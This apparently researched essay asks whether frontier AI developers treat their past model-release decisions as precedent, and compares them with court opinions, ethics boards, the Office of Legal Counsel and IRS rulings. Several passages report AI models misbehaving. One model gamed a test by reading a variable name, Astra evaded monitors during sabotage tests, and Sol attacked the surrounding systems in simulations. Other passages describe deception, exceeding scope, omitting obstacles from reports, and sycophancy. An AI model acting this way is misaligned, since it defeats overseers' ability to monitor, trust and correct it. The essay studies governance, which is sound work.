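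Later system cards refer back more loosely. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) said that the company's protections against hacking built on those for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. When OpenAI updated two of its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, it classified the new versions as High for both hacking and biology, the same as the originals, and on that basis gave them "the same set of safeguards".

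OpenAI also extended the category to models it had previously left out. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of its fast Instant models that OpenAI treated as High for hacking and biology. OpenAI then gave the classification to all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including the cheapest. A choice about one product had become something like a custom by May 2026, when OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework described this caution as the company's past practice.

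### A scoring convention that changed a result

OpenAI's biology tests contain a smaller but more exact example of a past choice affecting a later decision. Its models refuse many dangerous questions, so their raw scores can understate what they know, and OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer to correct for this. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this practice as "consistent with previous system cards".

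The convention of counting refusals as correct changed Astra's result on one test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI treats a score of 80%, the experts' level, as a warning sign. Astra's raw score was 63.3%, and the convention raised it to 90%. As a result, Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests for the High threshold instead of two. OpenAI concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High".

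OpenAI named its earlier practice, followed it and gave an independent reason for it. It also explained several departures from earlier practice. It dropped two older hacking tests because its models had nearly perfect scores on them. It retired a protein-binding test partly because some versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name that included "single_true".

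These are choices about measurement, which scientists routinely explain. OpenAI's explanations still help someone check whether it treats similar models alike, because changes in its tests can hide this. The company warns that readers should generally not compare Astra's scores directly with those in older system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

### What Anthropic promised with Opus 4.5

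When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. Such a report assesses whether a model might pursue its own goals and undermine its developers' work. Anthropic made the promise because it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating AI research, and because its assessments had become more subjective than it liked.

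In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, so its policy did not require an analysis of this kind. Anthropic published one anyway, "consistent with that commitment", giving something it had done at an earlier launch as its reason. This case is stronger evidence of precedent than Opus 4 because the written policy cannot explain the decision to publish.

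The earlier act was a promise, however, which commits a company only to what it announced. A precedent can reach further, because people can argue that its reasons also apply to cases nobody had in mind. The Opus 4.5 promise would not have helped an employee who thought Anthropic should keep some other safeguard from that launch.

Two weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic rewrote its policy and began requiring Risk Reports, so the earlier promise no longer mattered much on its own. The new requirement closely resembles that promise, but Anthropic's public list of changes does not link the two.

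Anthropic's releases of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5 are harder to interpret. In April 2026 the company gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The two releases don't show whether the people who approved Fable 5 thought they had to account for the April decision, or whether Anthropic simply finished building safeguards it had always planned. A lawyer might say that Anthropic had distinguished the April decision, because the ability was similar but the new safeguards justified wider access, but that is an inference from the outcome.

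### The release that OpenAI called a mistake

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. The company started withdrawing the update three days later. In a May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behavior was slightly off. It had launched the update anyway because its standard tests and trials with users looked good, a decision it described in the post as "the wrong call".

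OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behavior, including deception and unreliability, could block a launch even if the measurements looked good. It cited a past decision as a reason for the change, although as an example to avoid.

The GPT-4o case also shows why precedents at a company may be hard to find. OpenAI turned the lesson into a rule, which people who joined later could apply without ever hearing about the case. A rule is quicker to read than the history of a bad launch, but it leaves out the facts that would help someone judge a borderline case, such as how many testers had objected and how strongly.

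### Astra and its successors

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its top capability threshold for hacking. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal. OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

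OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company strengthened its safeguards, expanded testing and consulted outside experts in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. OpenAI then writes, "We are applying the same principle here." This is probably the closest any developer has come in public to arguing from its own precedent, because OpenAI took a principle from an earlier episode and applied it to a different danger.

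Two details weaken the example. First, the June 2025 episode was a set of preparations. OpenAI made a decision about an actual model a month later, when it released ChatGPT agent, whose danger it could not rule out, and the August post does not mention that release. Second, OpenAI credited its Preparedness Framework with guiding it through both episodes, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. A skeptic could reasonably conclude that the framework led to the slowdown and that the earlier episode only illustrated the framework.

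By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release. Its grounds included tests where attackers tried to trick the models into helping with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI had also built simulations based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. On September 3 OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organizations, keeping the most advanced hacking features for a smaller group of testers.

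OpenAI also published evidence against Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it revealed in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. The UK's AI Security Institute also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra would succeed.

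Someone deciding a later case could learn a good deal from all this, but not how much weight each ground carried or whether anybody argued for waiting. One of the numbers is also uncertain. On September 1 OpenAI gave Sol's rate in the simulations as 56%, but two days later OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave 48% for what appears to be the same test. Anyone citing the decision would want to know which figure the executives had seen.

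In most of its grounds, OpenAI compares Astra with Sol, the last major model it had approved. Sol's approval therefore has some influence on the decision about Astra, whether or not anyone calls it a precedent. Over many releases, such comparisons could also allow standards to slip.

The same comparison may explain OpenAI's next major decision, which went the other way. In late September the company cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) attributes the cancellation to the model's poor results on alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the model as more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed what it was supposed to do. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) also reports that it failed to meet the company's safety standards.

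Both decisions would fit a standard that each new model must behave at least as well as the last. They would also fit OpenAI's 2025 rule, adopted after the GPT-4o update, which listed deception among the reasons to block a launch. Jain's reported explanation was about the model's own results, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at OpenAI raised that rule or the decision on GPT-6 Astra.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company's announcement, reports that in two tests the model failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI evidently does not require improvement on every measure. An employee who wanted to know why some deception stopped one model's release but a narrower problem did not stop the next would need the reasoning behind both decisions.

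Developers do not seem to treat each other's decisions as precedents. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) observed that Astra's release "echoes" the restricted release of Mythos, but this was a journalist's comparison. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers, but none of them has to follow it. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on.

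The table applies the three tests to the main sequences.

| Earlier and later decision | Does the developer name the earlier one? | Does it treat it as a reason? | Does it explain a departure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, then Opus 4 | Yes | Doubtful; the policy already required caution | Yes, briefly |
| ChatGPT agent, then GPT-5 | Yes | Partly | No departure |
| Promise at Opus 4.5 launch, then Opus 4.6 report | Yes | Yes, as a promise | No departure |
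| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Unclear | Unclear | New safeguards suggest an explanation |
| GPT-4o update, then new launch rule | Yes | Yes, as a mistake | Yes |
| Biology preparations in June 2025, then Astra pause | Yes | Partly, alongside the framework | No departure |
| GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.1 Astra | Only a general comparison with earlier models | Unknown | Poor test results |

### What insiders have revealed

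The best-known account of insiders arguing over a past approval concerns GPT-4. In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's board was considering three contentious additions to the model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told it that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved all three. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one, according to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025).

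This is a journalist's reconstruction, but it suggests that people at the top of OpenAI used past approvals in argument, since Altman apparently expected the joint board's approval to reassure the directors. It also suggests that even a bare record allowed somebody to check whether an approval existed, which was what the directors were arguing over. That is a simpler question than what an approval of one feature implies for another.

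OpenAI staff who have spoken publicly about release decisions, such as Barak and Jain, have explained the particular decision they were discussing. No developer appears to have published minutes in which staff argue that an old release decision should settle a new one, and no court witness or outside reviewer appears to have described such an argument. This is weak evidence that staff don't argue this way, because outsiders have little view of internal discussions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) found that companies disclose how far they have delegated their research to AI agents voluntarily, sporadically and by their own measures. Outsiders can expect to learn even less about a conversation between executives.

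### Could the same rules and the same people explain it?

Written policies explain much of the consistency in these sequences. Anthropic's policy required caution about Opus 4, and OpenAI's framework required it to slow down over Astra. Having the same decision-makers could explain more of it, since one person's approvals of four models in a row will probably resemble each other. Pistillo and colleagues note that the most consequential decisions still rest with a few senior people, such as chief executives, chief scientists, Responsible Scaling Officers and members of safety committees.

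An earlier release decision can serve as precedent even if it exists only in an executive's memory. When considering a new model, the executive may think back to the last one and ask what has changed. But colleagues cannot consult that memory, and the company loses it when the executive leaves.

The best way to separate the effect of precedent from that of policy is to look for cases that the policy did not settle. Two of the sequences come close to being such cases. OpenAI described its classification of ChatGPT agent as a choice and then made the same choice for GPT-5. Anthropic's policy did not require the Opus 4.6 report, and the company cited its earlier promise. Both companies had committed themselves in public, so they may have been protecting their reputations. But precedent itself depends partly on that pressure, since people follow old decisions in part because others will notice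 if they don't.

Neither case tested the earlier decision much. Anthropic had to write a report, and OpenAI had to keep safeguards it had already built. More convincing evidence would come from a company that wanted to release a model despite one of its earlier decisions, and either held the model back or explained why the earlier decision was wrong. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, at what must have been a considerable cost, but has not publicly attributed this to an earlier decision.

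### When developers change the rules

Developers have also changed their commitments when these became hard to keep. Anthropic's policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a sixfold increase in the scale of training made a model dangerous. In its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted not only that some tests were late but also that, in one area, it had not designed its tests to establish that margin. It concluded that nobody could yet make such predictions with confidence, and amended the policy to note this. It also concluded from the year that its policies needed more flexibility.

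On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that it was about to apply for the first time. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, and the amended footnote excluded sophisticated insiders more generally. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change may have been sensible, since few companies could stop a skilled employee determined to steal, but the timing looks bad because Anthropic was about to have to meet the requirement it relaxed.

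The Obsolete article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of weakening another commitment around the same launch. Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as if it had reached the threshold, without determining that it had. On the EA Forum's copy of the article, a reader asked whether the company then had to do what it had promised once a model reached the threshold. This precautionary approach gives the public stronger safeguards sooner, but it may let a developer avoid other duties that depend on a formal finding.

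The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its whole policy. In early April it clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require a pause. An employee cannot cite this clarification to argue that Anthropic must pause.

Not every revision has loosened the rules. Anthropic's April 2026 changes gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers, and OpenAI tightened its controls in August. The developers have also explained many of their changes. But a company that can rewrite its policy before a hard decision has little need to address its earlier decisions, because it can announce a new rule and decide the case under that.

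There is moderate evidence that earlier decisions about public releases guide later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic name their past decisions and sometimes reason from them. They behave as if those decisions were persuasive, mostly when the decisions point toward caution or existing safeguards. There is no good evidence that either company considers itself bound by them.

### Internal deployment

There is much less evidence for models that developers use themselves. The fullest account concerns Astra. According to OpenAI's system card, the Preparedness Framework required safeguards even for internal use because of the model's hacking ability. The company introduced alignment tests that could block internal deployment, then a period of restricted access before more staff could use Astra models as coding agents. It also paused any work that did not meet the new security requirements.

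OpenAI said it was departing from its earlier, looser practice because the Hugging Face break-in had exposed weaknesses and a new test result suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. It did not say how it had approved earlier models for internal use, so readers cannot compare the old and new procedures in any detail.

OpenAI reported that its internal use of Astra had shaped the safeguards for the public launch, including a monitoring system based on the one it used for its own staff. An internal release decision can therefore affect a public one a few weeks later, even though outsiders see only the public decision.

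Similar cases probably came up often that summer. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters on any task that could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI said in August that its staff then reviewed the tasks one by one to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under new controls, others needed further changes, and many were still on hold weeks later. A researcher whose project stayed paused while a similar one restarted would have had good reason to ask why. OpenAI published the general requirements that came out of this work, but none of the individual rulings.

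OpenAI also wrote a rule for doubtful cases. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This resembles OpenAI's approach to capability thresholds, perhaps because both come from the same way of thinking, but staff can apply the rule without recalling an earlier alert.

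OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, again has a section on internal deployment. OpenAI may be making a habit of accounting for its internal use, which would let later readers compare the accounts. Two system cards in three months are too few to establish a practice, and both cover models that the company went on to release.

Models that are never released leave a much smaller public record. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased model that OpenAI later deactivated. OpenAI had not publicly named the model when Fortune (2026) reported this in September, so outsiders had no name by which to cite the decision. Yet staff approving another powerful internal model might learn more from that deactivation than from any successful launch.

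## How well does the comparison with unpublished court opinions fit?

Release decisions resemble unpublished court opinions mainly in who gets to see them. They differ on most of the other points lawyers debated, and some of those differences affect what a remedy would have to do.

### Judges, parties and cases

The comparison fails on independence. A federal appeals judge holds office for life and gains nothing when one side wins, whereas executives at Anthropic and OpenAI decide whether their own company's model is safe enough. They may judge honestly, but their employer loses revenue, and perhaps its lead over competitors, if a release is delayed. Precedent would also serve a different purpose at a developer. In court it protects litigants from being treated worse than earlier litigants with the same claim, while at a developer it would mainly hold the company to a standard it set before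 it knew which model would have to meet it.

Courts also hear two opposing sides, and the losing side has a strong motive to look for an earlier decision that helps it. A release decision has no opposing side, and the people who would suffer if an internal model proved dangerous usually don't know that anyone is deciding. The nearest equivalent is the colleague who writes a dissent report under OpenAI's September guidelines, which cover training runs. The lack of an opposing side is probably the most damaging difference, because a precedent has no effect if nobody has a motive to look it up. In public, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly name past decisions that favored caution, but outsiders cannot tell whether staff who want a quick approval cite the permissive ones in private.

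A third difference is that a court decides a case on a fixed record, while a model deployed internally can keep changing after it is approved. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that models used inside a company have no scheduled releases or customers who need a stable version, so staff can keep training them on company data and connecting them to other systems. A model that an executive approved in March may be able to do much more by May without anyone having made a second decision. The comparison with a court case therefore works for a public launch but poorly for internal use, unless the company specifies exactly which version and permissions each approval covers.

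### Reasons, access and citation

The comparison fits only partly on written reasons. Many unpublished opinions gave little explanation, and a system card or Risk Report is usually far longer. But most of it reports test results, which don't show how the executives weighed one result against another. There may be no document at all for internal deployment.

The comparison works best on access to past decisions. Developers' senior staff have the same advantage as the government litigants Robel surveyed, because they attend many approvals, while a new engineer or an outside evaluator sees only isolated ones.

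The secrecy takes a different form, however. Lawyers could often read unpublished opinions even when they could not cite them, so critics could check the courts' claims, as Hannon did. A developer's employees may be free to cite an internal release decision, but outsiders cannot read it. They therefore cannot run a study like Hannon's to show that supposedly routine approvals were not routine.

No developer is publicly known to forbid staff from citing past decisions, so the comparison with a citation ban is misleading. Staff lack a forum where they can raise an earlier decision and someone has to answer. Courts already had such a forum, so rule-makers could restore citation by removing a prohibition. A developer would have to create the forum, which is a larger change.

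### Appeal and binding force

The comparison fails on the right to appeal. The losing party in an unpublished appeal can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, although the Court rarely agrees. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published policy gives an employee who loses an argument over a release a comparable right to a fresh ruling on the merits.

The comparison fits better on binding force. Unpublished opinions do not bind later panels in most circuits, and there is no good evidence that release decisions bind anyone at a developer. But courts also issue thousands of published opinions that do bind, so a judge who ignores the unpublished ones must still follow those, while a developer has only its written policy, which it can amend.

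### Research ethics boards and their "local precedents"

The committees that review research at hospitals and universities offer a closer parallel. Since 1966, American institutions that receive federal money for research on people have needed one of these committees, called institutional review boards, to approve each study in advance. The boards judge projects that their own institution often wants to go ahead, and they apply loosely worded rules about "risk" and "benefit".

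The sociologist Laura Stark compares the thinking of institutional review boards to the reasoning by analogy that developed in Anglo-American law and medicine in the late nineteenth century (*Behind Closed Doors*, 2011). After six boards turned her down, she interviewed a national sample of board chairs and went back to those who had seemed most interested. Three boards let her observe and record their meetings.

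Stark found that board members compared a new study with cases they had already decided and rarely deliberated by applying broad rules, according to *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, the National Academies' summary of a workshop at which she spoke. She calls those earlier cases local precedents. Her earlier article, *Victims in Our Own Minds* (2007), defined local precedents as shorthand rules, based on previous cases, that help a board stay consistent with itself even when it disagrees with boards elsewhere.

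One of Stark's examples is a hypothetical study of whether employers screen former convicts differently by race. Eighteen boards considered the same proposal, and Inside Higher Ed, in an interview with her, described their responses as "very different". Stark saw the same pattern in the experience of Devah Pager, a researcher on employment discrimination who needed approval from several boards. Each board read the proposal in light of its own past cases. At a webinar summarized in *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), from the federal regulators OHRP and FDA, Stark argued that such differences do not prove that boards are arbitrary, because each may be faithfully following its own past decisions.

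Stark's findings call for caution because she observed only three boards in depth, and she acknowledges that they were among the better-functioning ones she had encountered. Other researchers attribute the differences between boards to uneven staffing, time and training, and a survey of responses alone cannot separate that explanation from hers. Her best evidence is the recordings, which show what members said while deciding, but no comparable recordings from a developer are public.

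If developers work the same way, two of them could read a phrase such as "significantly more capable" differently for years, each believing its reading was the obvious one. Their precedents might also lie more in the conditions they attach than in the approvals. In *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations* (Rubenstein, 2012), Stark says that boards approve about 95% of studies with modifications and seldom approve or reject one outright. A later board is therefore likely to ask what an earlier one required. A developer would similarly ask how much monitoring the last internal model needed.

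Stark's boards also relied mostly on members' memories for their precedents. She told the workshop that a board whose members seldom change tends to become rigid, while one with high turnover is likely to treat similar studies differently over time. Minutes may not help much. In one meeting Stark recorded, a psychologist persuaded his colleagues to stretch a rule for a researcher partly because he knew her to be "very conscientious". Someone who found only the approval on file might give the same latitude to a researcher nobody on the board knew.

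### The Office of Legal Counsel

The ethics boards resemble developers in how they may reason. The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the US Justice Department, resembles developers more in its position, because it advises the government that employs its lawyers. It tells the president and federal agencies what the law allows them to do. Just Security, a national security law journal, explains that many of these questions never reach a court and that the office's opinions have the force of law within the executive branch. The opinions can last a long time. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated President Trump, followed a 1973 Justice Department position that prosecutors cannot indict a sitting president.

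Trevor Morrison, a law professor who had worked in the Office of Legal Counsel, read all 1,191 of its publicly available opinions from January 1977 to January 2010. He found that the office rarely departed from its earlier opinions, according to Columbia Law School's *The Role of Precedent in the Office of Legal Counsel* (2010). Morrison (2011) later wrote that the office gives its own opinions particular weight and may protect presidential power more than an outsider would. In a 2014 case about the president's power to appoint officials while the Senate is in recess, Justice Antonin Scalia objected that after the first approval in 1921, later ones "rested more on precedent than on independent examination". Blackman (2014), in *The Value of OLC Opinions That Cite Precedent*, thought this might be the clearest judicial statement on what such opinions are worth.

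Morrison's finding is the best evidence here that a body inside an interested institution can follow its own decisions without a court forcing it to. Its one serious limit is that he could count only the opinions the office had released. First Branch Forecast's *39% of Office of Legal Counsel Opinions Kept from the Public* (2012) found that by January 2005 the office had put online 20 of its 187 opinions from George W. Bush's first term. The figures were 54 of 98 for Bush's second term and 40 of 63 for Barack Obama's presidency up to March 2012. The office may depart from precedent more or less often in the opinions it withholds.

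Critics object both to the office's secrecy and to how it chooses what to release. The office posts the opinions it has judged appropriate for publication. When Congress subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House Counsel, the department released a set of decades-old opinions that supported its claim that he was immune. Just Security's *Selective Disclosure of OLC Legal Opinions Isn't Enough* welcomed the documents but criticized their ad hoc release. Just Security's *Inching Toward a More Transparent Office of Legal Counsel* describes Obama-era advice on the debt ceiling that remained unreleased while scholars debated the same question. A developer can be similarly selective. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, pointed to the company's past caution without naming the cases.

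The office has also indexed its past decisions, evidently because its lawyers expected to need them again. No developer is publicly known to have done the same. The Knight Institute's online collection, *The OLC's Opinions*, includes the office's own indexes of its unclassified opinions from 1945 to February 1994, which the office intended to be comprehensive.

| Feature | Unpublished appeals opinions | Research ethics boards | Office of Legal Counsel | Developers' release decisions |
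|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker's position | Independent of both sides | Committee at the institution that hosts the study | Lawyers inside the government they advise | Executives of the company that built the model |
| Opposing sides | Yes | No, though researchers sometimes attend | Sometimes, when agencies disagree | No |
| What outsiders can read | Nearly everything since online databases | Little, as boards usually meet in private | A selection | System cards and redacted reports; little on internal deployment |
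| Who can overturn a decision | Full court or Supreme Court | Researchers have little recourse | The office, the Attorney General or the president | The company's leadership or board |
| Weight of past decisions | Persuasive in most circuits | Considerable in the boards Stark watched | Rarely departed from in public opinions | Persuasive at most, on public evidence |

### What survives for internal deployment

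The "shadow" part of "shadow body of law" fits best. Decisions about internal models are nearly invisible to outsiders, insiders can learn from them, and companies choose what to disclose. These decisions may also have large effects. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of public release because companies use their internal models to build the next ones.

Even so, the word can mislead. The courts' unpublished opinions were in the shadow of a large published body of law, from which readers could guess what the unpublished opinions contained. Internal deployment has almost no published counterpart. "Body" is doubtful too, since it implies a searchable collection, and the private decisions may be scattered messages and recollections. No public evidence establishes that they shape later internal decisions. It is plausible that they do, because people on Stark's boards and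 at the Office of Legal Counsel turned to old cases without a court ordering them to, but neither example shows that this happens at a developer.

### Law, policy or habit?

There is a good case for dropping the word "law". Law applies to people whether or not they agree with it, and somebody other than the interested party can enforce it. A release decision is a company's choice about its own product. If the same executives approve four similar models in the same way, this can be called a habit, or a policy if they were following a written text. They can also change that text when it becomes inconvenient, as the timing of Anthropic's narrower security standard suggests. Calling such a practice law could do harm by suggesting that developers already work under constraints and making outside regulation look less urgent.

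Part of this objection would also have ruled out the original phrase, since most courts denied that their unpublished opinions were precedent. Stark told Inside Higher Ed that our everyday experience of the law is a product of how people enact it. Taken alone, that view is too broad, since any office routine could then count as law.

A better reply is that neither "habit" nor "policy" fully describes these rulings. People can follow a habit without having a reason, whereas someone who distinguishes an earlier case has to give one. And someone has to interpret a policy. In a report on the US government, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, separates secret law from secret implementation. Letting one team use one model is closer to implementation, while deciding what "significantly more capable" means is closer to law, because the same reading can settle later cases. For most such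 rulings, "internal safety precedent" is still the more accurate term, but only where staff treat the earlier ruling as a reason.

The word "law" does fit when the text a developer interprets is itself a statute or an official code. Kwon and Casper found that, as of January 2026, California's law on frontier AI covered internal use but left key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Under the European Union's rules, developers of the most capable models must reassess them after a material change, but the developers themselves decide what counts as material. A company lawyer who concludes that retraining an internal model was not a material change has interpreted public law in private, much as the Office of Legal Counsel does, and the regulator may never learn that the question came up.

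## What happened when other institutions opened their private decisions?

In the early 1970s the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, interpreted tax law for about 30,000 taxpayers a year in private letters and published only about 650 formal rulings. A lawsuit and then an act of Congress made the letters public. A court also forced the National Labor Relations Board to release some of its private decisions, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, chose to release some of its own. All three are government agencies, so their experience applies only partly to a private company. But they met objections that an AI developer would probably raise too, and later events tested some of those objections.

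### Private tax rulings

A taxpayer planning an unusual transaction could ask the IRS in advance how it would treat the deal. The IRS replied with a private letter ruling, which applied the law to that taxpayer's facts, and did not let anyone else rely on it. When an IRS district director had a question about a tax return, headquarters answered with a similar document called a technical advice memorandum.

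IRS staff discarded most of these documents after four years. They kept the more useful ones in a permanent file, arranged by section of the tax code, with index cards that summarized the contents. The file filled more than 2,000 feet of shelves. Staff called it the "precedent" file before 1967, then restamped it "reference". The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see agency records, came into force in July 1967. It required agencies to open their "interpretations", and the IRS later argued that this meant only precedents. The new label suited that argument, but the court that heard it made no finding about why staff had changed the label.

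In February 1972 a nonprofit called Tax Analysts and Advocates asked the IRS for its unpublished rulings on how mining companies should calculate a particular deduction. The request covered two letter rulings, eight memoranda and six index cards. The IRS refused. It maintained that old rulings were not precedents because staff never cited them and each writer reached an independent conclusion. But it also told the court that if the law had not changed and the facts were similar, a new ruling was "bound to hold the same."

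Judge Aubrey Robinson ruled against the IRS in June 1973. Tax Notes' *Tax Analysts And Advocates v. IRS* (2000) reprints his opinion, which found that the agency used its old rulings as a court uses its old decisions, except that it never cited them. He added that a precedent is often only persuasive, so a ruling could be a precedent even though staff were free to depart from it.

This is much better evidence of internal precedent than anything public about AI developers, because it came from officials' sworn testimony and the agency's own manual. Someone who searched IRS rulings for references to earlier ones would have found none, and could easily have concluded that the old rulings had no influence. Similarly, an AI developer may rely on past approvals even if its system cards never mention them.

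The secrecy was also uneven. Tax lawyers shared rulings with each other and with clients who had similar problems, and the IRS knew this. Robinson concluded that this had created a body of "private law" open to knowledgeable practitioners and anyone who could afford to hire them. The IRS warned that disclosure might end the rulings program. Robinson accepted that disclosure might disrupt it but saw little basis for fearing grave damage, since the people most likely to challenge a ruling could often get it already. In any case, the Act gave him no discretion to refuse disclosure.

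In 1974 an appeals court partly reversed the IRS's loss, holding that the agency must disclose letter rulings but could withhold technical advice memoranda, because these dealt directly with tax returns, which another statute kept confidential. The opinion appears in Tax Notes' *FOIA Requires Disclosure of Letter Rulings*. Tax Analysts sued again, and in *Tax Analysts & Advocates v. IRS* (1975) the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled partly in its favor but postponed any plan for access while the Supreme Court considered a similar case. The Senate Finance Committee's *Public Inspection of IRS Private Letter Rulings* (1975) records a hearing that November on whether Congress should step in.

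### Public but not precedent

In 1976 Congress opened both kinds of document to everyone by adding section 6110, *Public inspection of written determinations*, to the tax code. In 1977 the Supreme Court vacated the disclosure order in the similar case, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Fruehauf Corporation v. Internal Revenue Service*.

Before opening a ruling to the public, staff delete names, addresses and identifying numbers. IRS instructions also tell them to replace a date with a symbol if the date could identify the taxpayer. Section 6110 lets everyone read the rulings but bars anyone from using or citing them as precedent, as the IRS reminds readers of its online collection. A likely reason is workload, since officials would have to check each letter far more carefully if it could commit the agency to thousands of other taxpayers. Rule 32.1 later took a different approach to unpublished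 court opinions, letting lawyers cite them and leaving each court to decide their weight.

The rulings can still help a taxpayer avoid a penalty. A taxpayer who substantially understates the tax due can face a penalty of 20% of the resulting underpayment, but can avoid it by showing "substantial authority" for the position taken. The Treasury's regulation on these penalties counts private letter rulings and technical advice memoranda issued after October 31, 1976 as authority. Suppose a company claims a deduction because the IRS allowed a similar one in a published letter to another taxpayer. The company cannot use the letter as precedent for the deduction, but if it loses, the letter may help it avoid the penalty.

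The regulation also gives older rulings less weight, and those more than ten years old generally get very little. A ruling also loses weight to the extent that staff deleted information that may have affected its conclusion. This is sensible because a reader cannot tell whether a deleted fact distinguishes the old case from the new one.

The rulings program survived disclosure, despite a prediction that disclosure might end it. In the late 1990s the IRS was still issuing letters and still resisting the release of some. Tax Analysts had to sue for the letters that refused or revoked an organization's tax exemption, and the appeals court didn't reverse a decision in the agency's favor until 2003. The IRS lawyers' note on that defeat, called an *Action on Decision*, begins with a warning that taxpayers must not cite the note as precedent.

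Redaction of this kind would work badly at an AI developer. Removing a name hides a taxpayer among thousands of others, but a developer approves only a few major models a year. Readers would still recognize the model if a decision record left out its name but described an unreleased system with exceptional hacking ability, reviewed in August 2026. To hide the model's identity, the company would have to remove the facts that make the record useful.

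### Why the Supreme Court opened some memoranda and not others

The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold internal memoranda that an opponent in a lawsuit could not normally obtain. Read broadly, this exemption would cover almost any document in which one official explains a decision to another. In 1975 the Supreme Court limited the exemption in a case about the National Labor Relations Board.

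An employer or union that believes the other side has broken labor law files a charge with one of the Board's regional directors. The Board can hear the case only if its General Counsel, who acts as prosecutor, files a complaint, and no court can review a refusal to file one. To keep the regions consistent, the General Counsel required directors to send certain questions to Washington. Lawyers there read earlier advice on similar cases, and the General Counsel sent the director an Advice Memorandum with the decision and the reasons. If someone appealed a director's refusal to file a complaint, the General Counsel's office answered in an Appeals Memorandum.

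After the retailer Sears, Roebuck had a charge refused on the basis of an Advice Memorandum, it asked in July 1971 for five years of memoranda on the same subjects, arguing that they were the only law on some issues. The General Counsel declined. He wrote that his office had several thousand memoranda denying appeals and that, in his view, they had no significance as precedent. This resembles the IRS's position. However, the lawyers in Washington kept a subject index of past advice and consulted it, which was hard to reconcile with his view.

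His successor offered to release the memoranda in closed cases but did not consider the office bound to keep doing so. The trial judge ordered disclosure anyway, partly because the office could reverse a voluntary policy. Most of what AI developers publish about their decisions is also voluntary, so they could stop publishing it.

In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), Justice Byron White wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the National Labor Relations Board had to disclose and index memoranda telling a regional director to dismiss a charge. The Board could keep a memorandum private if it told the director to file a complaint.

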